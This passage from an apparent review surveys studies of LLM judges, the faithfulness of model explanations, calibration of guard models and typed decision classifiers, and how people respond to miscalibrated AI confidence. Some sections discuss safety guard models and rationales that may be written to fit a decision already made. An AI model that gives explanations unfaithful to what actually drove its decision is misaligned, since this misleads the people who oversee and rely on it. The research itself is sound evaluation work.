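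The proposed remedy is to make the judge collect evidence before scoring the summaries. It first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It can't edit the notes afterwards, and it must use only them to score and rank the summaries. With this procedure, the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons. The labels changed either candidate's share of wins by at most one percentage point, and the confident tone added at most two points. Prompting the judges to consider the same four criteria without this procedure made them more sensitive to tone than the ordinary prompt did.

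These results are promising, but a judge that always declared a tie would also be unaffected by labels. A developer should check that the procedure still identifies the better summary when the summaries differ in quality.

Tapwal and colleagues use a standard they call cue invariance, under which irrelevant labels should change neither the verdict nor the explanation. This is a sensible requirement for a judge, but it differs from faithfulness. A judge that picks a summary because of its label, and gives the label as its reason, violates cue invariance even though its explanation is faithful. If the verdict changes with the label but the explanation always cites the summary's fluency, the explanation is stable but unfaithful. Counterfactual and hint tests can detect this second case.

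### Teaching scores and the sentences behind them

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) also compared attributions with models' stated reasons, as Fayyaz and colleagues did, but for models that grade teaching. It used 6,005 15-minute transcript segments from elementary mathematics lessons. An expert had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each segment from 1 to 7.

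They compared eight small language models, fine-tuned to predict the rating, with nine larger models prompted to give one. For the fine-tuned models, they computed a Shapley value for each sentence. They asked each prompted model to list the numbers of the ten most influential sentences, so these "rationales" contained no free text. They then deleted the ten top-ranked sentences one at a time and had the same model re-rate the transcript after each deletion. For six of the models, they also deleted random sentences of similar length.

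| Model | Source of the ranking | Average fall per deletion, ranked | Average fall per deletion, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | Shapley values | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | Shapley values | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | Shapley values | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | its own list | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | its own list | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | its own list | 0.003 | 0.002 |

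The falls are in points on the seven-point scale, so deleting all ten sentences lowered BERT large's rating by about 0.33.

Bueno and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are substantially more faithful than the models' own lists. The results above don't support such a strong conclusion, since Qwen3 235B's own list produced the largest fall. Averaged over all 17 models, the fall per deletion was 0.018 for the Shapley rankings and 0.017 for the lists.

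Even those averages are not directly comparable, because ratings vary much more for some models than for others. The standard deviation of the ratings was 0.16 for DeBERTa V3 large and 0.77 for Mistral Small. The total fall was therefore about 0.3 standard deviations for DeBERTa and 0.04 for Mistral, a much bigger difference than in the raw figures.

The stronger evidence for Shapley values comes from testing one model's sentence rankings on another. Deleting the top sentence in a fine-tuned model's Shapley ranking often changed a prompted model's rating sharply. In the reverse test, deleting the sentences on a prompted model's list affected the fine-tuned models much less than deleting those with the highest Shapley values. This result is less informative because the lists were supposed to explain the prompted model's rating. The two methods also chose very different sentences, sharing only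 one or two of their top ten on average.

None of these explanations would help a teacher much, because the ratings were poor. DeBERTa V3 large, the most accurate model, was off by 0.96 points on average, which is no better than giving every segment the median rating. The best prompted model was off by 1.02 points.

### Words for and against a decision

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared free-text explanations with evidence from a separate, simpler classifier. The language model DeepSeek-R1 classified film reviews, news articles and descriptions of entities such as companies and albums, and explained each answer. Patil also trained linear classifiers on the same tasks. In a linear classifier, each word makes a contribution to the logit of a class:

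contribution = (weight of the word in the text) × (coefficient of the word for the class).

A word has a high weight if it is frequent in this text but rare in others. Suppose the linear classifier labels a review negative. If "dull" has a weight of 0.3 and a coefficient of 4 for the negative class, it contributes 0.3 × 4 = +1.2 and counts as supporting the label. If "superb" has a weight of 0.2 and a coefficient of −5, it contributes 0.2 × −5 = −1.0 and counts as contradicting it. Patil took up to five of the strongest words of each kind and measured what share appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

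| Data | DeepSeek-R1's answer | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | correct | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| Entities | incorrect | 30.2% | 21.1% |
| News | correct | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| News | incorrect | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | correct | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Film reviews | incorrect | 21.2% | 19.8% |

Explanations of correct answers mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones. Patil calls this the support–contra asymmetry. It also appeared with another kind of linear classifier and with three or seven words instead of five.

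Patil's description of the experiments defines the two kinds of word by the class that the linear classifier predicted, which may not be the class DeepSeek-R1 chose. The asymmetry therefore does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek-R1's explanations of its errors cite evidence against its own answers. Suppose a review is negative, the linear classifier gets it right and DeepSeek-R1 calls it positive because of "superb". An explanation that mentions "superb" is then consistent with DeepSeek-R1's answer, and may well be faithful, but the word counts as contradicting. The asymmetry could arise simply because the two classifiers disagree more often when DeepSeek-R1 is wrong.

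An outside classifier may also rely on different evidence from the language model. Patil checked this on the news articles by deleting words and running DeepSeek-R1 again. Its accuracy was 84.7% on the original articles, 84.8% without the linear classifier's top supporting words and 85.4% with random words deleted. Deleting the top supporting words therefore hardly changed DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, perhaps because other words carried the same information.

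Deleting the contradicting words had a larger effect, raising accuracy to 87.7%, so some of those words affected DeepSeek-R1's predictions. Accuracy could rise in this way if the linear classifier was often right where DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, because the deletions would then remove the words that had misled DeepSeek-R1. Patil therefore describes the measure as agreement with external evidence, not as direct faithfulness.

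### Rationales and calibration

A model that writes a rationale before answering bases its answer partly on that text, so the rationale can change the score as well as explain it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, once with labels only and once with a rationale before each label. They sampled ten answers to each test question, took the most common one as the model's answer, and used its share of the ten as the confidence.

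Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks but improved calibration on 12, with the largest improvement in arithmetic. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.612 after training on labels only and 0.057 after training with rationales. Much of this gap arose because training on labels only made calibration worse. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.215 when it answered directly.

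Changes in accuracy and calibration were closely related across tasks, with a correlation of 0.97. The fitted line was

reduction in ECE = 0.75 × (gain in accuracy) + 0.046.

According to this line, rationales improve calibration unless they lower accuracy by more than about six percentage points. Part of this relation is arithmetical, because if a model is overconfident and its confidence stays the same, each extra point of accuracy removes a point of calibration error. The results therefore don't show that writing a rationale makes a model better at estimating its own uncertainty. It may mainly help the model get more answers right on tasks that need several steps.

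To find out why rationales sometimes lowered accuracy, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with meaningless sequences of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of label-only training, so the content of the rationales had caused the drop. They also examined 100 questions that only the model trained with rationales got wrong. The rationale was illogical or missed the point in 75, merely repeated the question in 23, and contradicted the answer in only 2. A bad rationale can thus be consistent with a wrong answer, and may have caused it.

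More recent results are mixed. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning lowered the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.741 to 0.474 on Humanity's Last Exam and from 0.144 to 0.096 on GPQA Diamond. Average confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, the harder benchmark, fell by only about 0.09, so most of the improvement there must have come from higher accuracy. The model's decisions on that benchmark rarely matched its stated confidence, doing so in 12% of cases with reasoning and 18% without. Mattei and Loureiro, by contrast, list step-by-step reasoning among the risks to calibration.

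Gani and colleagues found that training on reasoning can change a model's wording without a matching change in its internal confidence. They compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence rose slightly on both measures. For Qwen2.5-7B, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one measure of internal confidence rose slightly and the other fell from 0.91 to 0.82. The fine-tuned models wrote more hesitations and corrections, so they would seem much less sure to a reader. The comparison did not include accuracy, so the more cautious wording may still have been closer to how often the models were right.

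## Audits of released classifiers

Guard models are language models that label each request to a chatbot, and often each reply, as safe or unsafe. They do much the same job as the harassment classifier in the examples above. Many guard models and some typed decision models have public weights, so researchers can compare their scores with labelled data without the developers' help.

### Calibration of guard models

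Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public data sets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. A guard model writes its label as text, so they took the logits of the two label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and converted them into probabilities that add up to 1. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a historical baseline. The table gives the average ECE in percent, before and after temperature scaling.

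| Model | Requests, before | Requests, after | Replies, before | Replies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 22.7 | 19.4 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 18.3 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 |
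| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 |

Most models were overconfident, and several scored the majority of their decisions above 0.9. Calibration also varied widely between data sets, which the averages don't show. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of requests and 68.1% on another.

The data sets account for some of the measured miscalibration. Two of the seven request sets contain only harmful requests, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier would look miscalibrated on them. Suppose such a classifier gives ten requests a score of 0.8 for "unsafe" and eight of them are harmful. If a data set includes only those eight, the classifier is right 100% of the time at a score of 0.8, so its ECE is 0.2.

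Temperature scaling improved calibration on requests less than the table suggests, because Liu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on one small set, XSTest, and included that set in the averages. On the other six sets, the average ECE for requests fell for three models and rose for the other three.

They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It gives the model a blank input, records the scores and divides all later scores by them. WildGuard gave a blank request a 0.995 probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. An unsafe score of 0.01 becomes 0.67. This reduced WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% or less on the two sets of harmful requests, where a model that confidently labels everything unsafe is perfectly calibrated. On a mixed set, it raised the ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%. For the other five models, contextual calibration lowered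 the average ECE on requests.

Liu and colleagues used the three Llama-Guard models to classify blank replies to 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. A blank reply is harmless in both cases, but the average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after harmless requests and only 16% to 29% after harmful ones. The models' scores for a reply therefore depend heavily on the request, so an explanation that highlighted only words in the reply would leave out much of what drove the score.

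### Guard models that write reasons

Some newer guard models write a reason before they give a label, and the two can conflict. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, use the term under-enforcement for cases where the reason identifies a danger but the label is "safe", and over-enforcement for the reverse. They measure consistency with two ratings by an automatic evaluator. Policy grounding is how well the reason applies a written safety policy to the text, and decision entailment is whether the label follows from the reason. The overall score is

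consistency = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment,

where λ sets the weight of each part.

ConsisGuard is a guard model fine-tuned on reasons written by a teacher model. The teacher model received the policy, a text and the correct label, and wrote a reason for that label. Only the most consistent reasons were used for fine-tuning. A later training step adjusted the parts of the network involved in writing reasons and choosing labels, so that their activity matched the patterns seen in consistent examples. The 7-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 81.6 on requests, compared with 80.8 for GuardReasoner, an earlier guard model that writes reasons. Under-enforcement and over-enforcement both became less common.

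The consistency scores are hard to interpret. Removing the adjustment to the network lowered consistency on requests from 9.39 to 9.11, but the paper's two scores for the same untrained base model differ by more, with 8.02 in one comparison and 8.39 in another. A standard preference-based training method scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency, 9.65 against 9.36, but lower on F1.

An average can also hide the most serious failures. Suppose a consistency score gives equal weight to how well grounded the reason is and whether the label agrees with it, each scored from 0 to 10. If 95 of 100 outputs are perfect and the other five have well-grounded reasons but contradictory labels, the average is still 9.75. Separate rates of under-enforcement and over-enforcement are more useful to a platform.

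Even perfect consistency would not establish faithfulness, because the evaluator only compares texts and does not test what influenced the label. ConsisGuard's training examples were justifications of labels that the teacher already had.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that is easier to test. ARBITER writes the strongest case that a request is safe and the strongest case that it is unsafe, then compares them and gives a label. If the label is "unsafe", it also lists the words or phrases in the request that it relied on. A tester can check whether the decision depends on those phrases, as with any extracted highlight, and Islam and colleagues report that it does.

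The phrases ARBITER gives matched annotated ones with an F1 between 67 and 78 on the data sets used for training. This measures plausibility, and ARBITER was trained to reproduce such annotations. ARBITER writes the phrases after the label, so they cannot have influenced the label. It also gives no phrases for requests it labels safe, so they cannot help an auditor learn why it missed a harmful request.

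In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) questions whether moderation needs written reasoning. Na trained the same base models on the same 127,465 examples, with and without a written reason before the label. F1 for the Llama-3.2-1B model was 81.35 with reasons and 81.42 without. For T5-base, a smaller model, it was 72.97 with reasons and 80.02 without. LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that writes no text, reached 82.90 using about a hundredth of the compute of the reasoning models.

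ARBITER's results don't refute this. With ordinary training, adding the two opposing cases lowered F1 in eight of nine comparisons. ARBITER beat the version without reasoning in eight of nine only after Islam and colleagues changed the training objective to give the label more weight. They did not report results for a model trained with the new objective but without reasoning, so the gain could come from the objective alone.

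Na also argues that the reasoning is often written to fit a decision the model has already made. When Na had a guard model regenerate its reasoning, the majority label changed for only about 5% of inputs. A simple classifier could also predict the final label from the model's internal state near the start of the reasoning. Neither result shows that the label is independent of the reasoning, because a model that reasons reliably would also reach the same label each time. A stronger test would replace the reasoning with different text, as Zaman and Srivastava did.

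The evidence supports only the conclusion that small models don't need written reasons to do well on current moderation benchmarks. Na suggests that these benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to make a difference. Dropping the reasons also helps when false alarms must be very rare. The reasoning model's scores were concentrated near 0 and 1, so it caught fewer harmful texts than LeanGuard under that limit.

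### Calibration and the number of options

Typed decision models let the caller supply the possible answers, so the same model may choose between two options in one request and twelve in the next. Khan and Misri (2026) found in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* that calibration can depend on the number of options. They tested Laya, the smallest model in Delaunay's audit, on 1,065 items such as support tickets and product reviews.

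The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.073 over all items but averaged 0.143 across the four groups of questions. The overall figure looks acceptable because overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another partly cancelled out. On the 270 questions with twelve options, the average score was 0.947, but only 72.2% of the answers were right. On the 681 questions with three to five options, the average score was 0.633, and 68.7% were right.

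Laya's own settings contribute to the problem. Laya stores a different temperature for each range of option counts, and applies 1.0 for six to ten options but 0.5 for eleven or more. A temperature of 0.5 doubles all the logits. Suppose the best of ten options has a logit of 3 and the others have logits of 0, so its score is 0.69. If the caller adds an irrelevant eleventh option, also with a logit of 0, the best option's score rises to 0.98. Any explanation based on probabilities would change too.

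Khan and Misri found that fitting one temperature to all questions raised the overall expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.073 to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite corrections. Fitting a separate temperature for each group lowered the average group ECE from 0.143 to 0.073, and ten labelled items per group were enough for most of the improvement.

The target error rate among accepted answers was about 10%. A single threshold accepted only 6.9% of the items with the original scores and 46.3% with recalibrated scores. Separate thresholds for each group accepted 45.4% without recalibration, so most of the benefit came from treating the groups separately.

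A language model wrote and labelled all the items, so the figures measure agreement with that model. The correction helped 31 of 33 versions of Laya when the fitting and test items came from the same mix of data sets, but only 21 when the test items came from a data set not used for fitting.

### Thresholds, typing errors and languages

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, compared several versions of Laya with Jev, a commercial typed decision model. In the main test, each model chose among five interpretations of a request to a voice assistant, in Portuguese or English. Jev was well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.02 in both languages. One version of Laya had an ECE of 0.232 in English because its scores were too low, and temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.022.

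Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so a score of 1.00 can represent any probability from 0.995 up. Of 728 Portuguese answers with a score of 1.00, 724 were right, which is consistent with good calibration.

Many applications accept answers that score above a threshold and send the rest to a person. A developer who wants to promise that 95% of the accepted answers will be right may choose the lowest threshold that reaches 95% on a labelled sample. A threshold that only just reaches the target on the sample will fall short on new data about half the time. Brom and Weigang simulated repeated sampling in 190 evaluations, and this method missed its target too often in 147 of them.

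A stricter procedure, Learn then Test, accepts a threshold only if strong statistical evidence supports it. It kept the failure rate within 5% in all 190 evaluations but accepted fewer answers. For Jev in Portuguese with a 99% target, it accepted an average of 338 answers per 1,000, compared with 848 for the simple method.

Neither procedure protects against a change in the data. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on clean text, then applied them to messages with swapped words, missing punctuation and accents, and typing errors in 10% of the words. The last two columns show how often the accepted answers fell below the 95% target.

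| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Target missed, clean | Target missed, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

The accuracy losses are small, but the thresholds allowed for little loss. Adding noise to the training data recovered about half of the lost accuracy in Portuguese without lowering accuracy on clean text.

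A typing error could also change decisions that had high scores. The fine-tuned Laya classified "open temperature" as a question about the weather with a probability of 0.9993, but removing an "e" from the second word changed the decision to "play music". A single typing error could change the decision for 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. The median original probability of these decisions was 0.9999. This isn't necessarily a calibration failure, since calibration concerns how often answers to the original texts are right.

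A threshold chosen in one language can fail in another even when the scores are well calibrated. With a threshold chosen in English, Jev met the 95% target in only 8 of 51 other language versions, although its ECE was never above 0.030. This is probably because Jev was right about 96% of the time in English, so a very low threshold could accept almost every answer and still meet the target. In a language where Jev is right only 90% of the time, the same threshold accepts too many low-scoring answers.

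### Recalibration in another domain

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how well a correction fitted on one kind of task works on another. They used language models as judges, and each judge read an answer to a question and stated its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the answer was correct. The questions came from eight domains, including mathematics, programming and summarising.

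For every pair of domains, they fitted corrections on 24 labelled items from one domain and tested them on the other. They compared these with corrections fitted on 16 labelled items from the target domain. The table shows averages for eight small judges. The Brier scores after correction are calculated from the reported average changes.

| Correction | Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
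| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling, other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, all other domains together | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, target domain | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, target domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the target domain were more useful than 24 from another domain. Temperature scaling transferred between domains better than Platt scaling, probably because most of the judges were overconfident in every domain and a temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. Platt scaling also fits an offset, which depends on how often answers were correct in the domain where it was fitted.

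However, the corrections mainly removed overconfidence, so the gains are weak evidence that these judges are good. A judge that ignored its input and always answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, and even the best correction did barely better.

Platt scaling fitted on another domain helped better judges less and harmed them more. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made the scores worse in 55% of transfers. It also worsened the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge tested, on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the target domain improved them.

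Afrin and Shihab show that comparing how often answers are correct in two domains can fail to reveal a bad transfer. Suppose half the answers get a score of 0.25 and half get 0.75, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in the original domain, so half the answers there are correct. If 75% of the low-scored answers and 25% of the high-scored ones are correct in a new domain, the overall share is still half, but every score is wrong by 0.5. In their experiments, the difference in this share between domains correlated only weakly with the harm from transferring a correction. The correlation was 0.25, which could easily be due to chance, and it was 0.09 when another model wrote the answers.

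Each domain had only 40 items, so the result for any single pair is unreliable. The averages still give a good reason to label a few cases from the new domain before relying on an old correction.

### Explanations and fragile decisions

A caller may also want an explanation to show whether a small change to the input would overturn a decision, which can't be determined from the score. For a Portuguese question about the time difference between California and New York, the fine-tuned Laya gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.997, but removing the word "horária" ("time") lowered that probability by 0.995. For a request for calendar notifications, the probability was 0.9999, and removing any one word had almost no effect because the others carried the same information.

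Brom and Weigang ran the models on every possible subset of a request's words. They divided requests with more than eight words into eight parts, so each model needed at most 256 runs per request. The results show directly which single words or combinations a decision depends on. Single words and pairs accounted for a median of 86% to 93% of the variation in Laya's log-odds, so for short requests a caller rarely needs to consider larger groups.

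Leave-one-out attribution was among the least reliable ways to rank words. Removing words in order of their Shapley values made the log-odds fall faster for both models in both languages. To test whether explanations could detect redundant words, Brom and Weigang trained Laya on data containing two invented words, either of which alone determined the answer. A measure of interaction between pairs of words identified this redundancy with an F1 of 0.90, even when Brom and Weigang rounded the probabilities as Jev does.

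Rounding was a bigger problem for measuring the size of an effect. A score rounded to 1.00 means the log-odds are above 5.29. If removing a word lowers the score to 0.97, the log-odds must have fallen by at least 1.63. But if the score stays at 1.00, the word may have had a large effect or none. In 60% to 70% of Jev's decisions, at least one word or group of words could be shown to support the decision, but the most important one could be identified in only 17% to 21%.

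An explanation also applies only to the options and model version used to compute it. When Brom and Weigang replaced the three least relevant of the five options, Laya's decision or second choice changed in about 75% of cases. Two versions of Jev made the same decision on 98.6% of Portuguese requests, but for 13% of the words or word groups, the possible effects in the two versions did not overlap.

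A classifier's decision may depend partly on something other than the request. Given the options and a blank request, the fine-tuned Laya still picked the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 18% before fine-tuning. It had apparently learned which answers were common in the training data. Attributions to words can't reveal this, but a caller can check for it by sending one blank request.

These explanations predict what happens when words are deleted. They may not predict the effect of a typing error, because a misspelt word leaves new text in the input that may support a different answer.

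### Audits that measure both properties

Of the studies discussed here, only the audits by Delaunay and by Brom and Weigang measured both calibration and the faithfulness of explanations on the same released models. Liu and colleagues, Khan and Misri, and Afrin and Shihab studied scores. The main results for ConsisGuard and ARBITER concern the accuracy of their labels and the quality of their explanations.

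Separate audits of calibration and explanation faithfulness can't show whether the two kinds of error affect the same decisions. Suppose one audit of 1,000 flagged posts finds 100 in groups whose scores are much too high, and another audit of the same posts finds 100 with unfaithful explanations. Between 0 and 100 posts could have both problems. If 100 do, moderators can't rely on either the score or the explanation for those posts. If none do, 200 posts have a problem, but each still has either a sound score or a faithful explanation.

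Brom and Weigang compared each decision's score with the faithfulness of its explanation. For leave-one-out explanations, the relation changed direction between versions of Laya. In Portuguese, more confident decisions had more faithful explanations before fine-tuning and less faithful ones afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.38 and 0.25. Part of this may be an artefact, because the deletion test divides by the original probability. With Shapley values, more confident decisions had slightly more faithful explanations in every version tested, but the effect was too small for a caller to use in deciding which explanations to trust.

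These comparisons are based on how high the scores are and don't test whether they are calibrated. To test whether faithfulness is linked to calibration, an auditor could group the decisions by how faithful their explanations are and compute the ECE of each group.

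## Experiments on people shown miscalibrated confidence

People usually see an explanation and a score together, so if an experiment changes both, researchers cannot tell which one persuaded the participants. Several experiments have varied only the confidence shown beside the advice. In most of them, the researchers scripted the advice and its confidence instead of using a working classifier, so they could control how far the confidence differed from the advice's accuracy.

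### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone. They then saw advice from a simulated AI system, labeled as high, medium or low confidence but given without an explanation, and could change their answer. The advice was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study were right about 26% of the time.

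The researchers called a label calibrated if it put high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated ones, and five had medium confidence. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated ones.

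Two further measures describe the errors. Automation bias, a form of overreliance, applies to people who started with the right answer and received wrong advice. It compares the odds that they ended up wrong with the odds that they stayed right. Conservatism bias applies to people who started with the wrong answer and received right advice. It compares the odds that they stayed wrong with the odds that they corrected themselves. Both measures are ratios and equal 1 when the two outcomes are equally common.

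| Puzzles | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Perceived usefulness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated labels | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.21 |
| Miscalibrated labels | 0.46 | 6.29 | 2.09 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance. People who started with a wrong answer usually ignored correct advice labeled low-confidence, while those who started with the right answer usually kept it even when wrong advice was labeled high-confidence.

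The automation bias is the same for miscalibrated labels as for high-confidence labels because wrong advice counts as miscalibrated exactly when its label shows high confidence. The figures therefore measure how much more readily people follow advice that sounds confident, not a separate effect of calibration.

### Calibration and separation

Strictly speaking, the label on a single puzzle cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. On the eight "calibrated" puzzles, high confidence always meant right advice and low confidence always meant wrong advice. On the seven "miscalibrated" puzzles, the reverse was true. An ordinary overconfident classifier, by contrast, is usually still right more often when its score is higher. For example, it may be right on only 70% of the posts it scores 0.95, but on an even smaller share of those it scores 0.60.

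The experiment therefore compared confidence that was always high for correct advice and low for wrong advice with confidence that was always the reverse. Participants saw both kinds mixed together. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label correctly indicated whether the advice was right on eight, so the labels overall were barely better than chance.

The puzzles may also explain part of the gap. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, and a solution that is easy to recognise once suggested would raise accuracy under any label. With only seven or eight puzzles on each side, one or two with such solutions could affect the gap. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend randomising the order in future work.

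*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) studied separation directly, measuring it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen piece of right advice has higher confidence than a randomly chosen piece of wrong advice. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which advice is right. In the experiment, 110 people judged which of four colours had the most dots in an animation, saw a simulated system's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials.

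Li and Steyvers also derived how accurate an ideal user would be:

accuracy = h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], with r = (logit h − logit θ)/d − d/2.

Here h is the user's chance of being right unaided, θ is the system's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The separation d is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average log-odds of confidence for right advice and for wrong advice. The last column below applies the formula with h = 0.55.

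| System's accuracy | AUC | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Better separation between a system's confidence in its right answers and its confidence in its wrong ones was enough by itself to raise final accuracy from 67% to 78%. A system with 55% accuracy and good separation helped people more than one with 66% accuracy and poor separation.

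The formula does not include calibration. Adding the same amount to the log-odds of every score makes a system overconfident but leaves d unchanged, so a user who knows how often the system is right at each score loses nothing. Miscalibration harms people who take the scores at face value, so it matters whether they notice it.

### Scores that are slightly too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a more realistic kind of miscalibration. Participants identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and were right about 65% of the time without help. The AI advice they received was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

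The first experiment had 126 participants in three groups of 42. They did ten practice tasks with no feedback, answered questions about the system, and then did 30 more tasks. Only 29% of the underconfident system's users and 26% of the overconfident system's users correctly described the miscalibration, and most thought their system's confidence was about right. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

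A second experiment with 126 new participants was the same except for the practice tasks. The researchers told participants whether the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, gave feedback after each practice task, and reported the system's accuracy at the end of practice. This time, 76% and 74% recognised the miscalibration.

| System | Advice adopted | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (points) |
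|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident, not told | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| Calibrated, not told | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| Overconfident, not told | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| Underconfident, told | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| Calibrated, told | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| Overconfident, told | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

Misuse is switching to wrong advice, and disuse is not switching to right advice. The disuse figures are high in every group, probably because they include cases where the advice was right and already matched the participant's first answer, so only the differences between groups are informative.

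Among people who had not been told that the confidence was miscalibrated, overconfidence increased misuse and underconfidence increased disuse. In both cases, shifting average confidence by ten points removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice.

Telling people about overconfidence reduced misuse but increased disuse, so accuracy hardly improved. Trust in the system's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before. Feedback alone can't explain this, because users of the calibrated system received the same kind of feedback and their trust did not fall significantly. The warning may have been too strong, because its example described a system with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap twice as large as the actual one.

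The reaction to underconfidence is harder to justify. Participants who were told that a system was more accurate than its scores suggested should have followed it more, but their trust also fell, and they adopted its advice about as rarely as participants who had not been told. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a system as they would a coworker, taking low confidence as a lack of skill and overconfidence as arrogance.

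### Learning from feedback

People can correct for miscalibration if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether a simulated system was right, and learned the answer after each judgment. The system was right half the time. Participants could rely only on its stated confidence, because the animations they watched had equal numbers of dots in each colour. In three of the four groups, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, but it was shifted up or down in two of them. In the fourth group, high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong.

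| Confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Overconfidence misled people at first, but by the end it made no difference. Li and Steyvers modelled the learning as

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence,

where b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to confidence, and both change after each outcome. This has the same form as Platt scaling, so the participants were in effect recalibrating the scores in their heads. With the overconfident system, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9.

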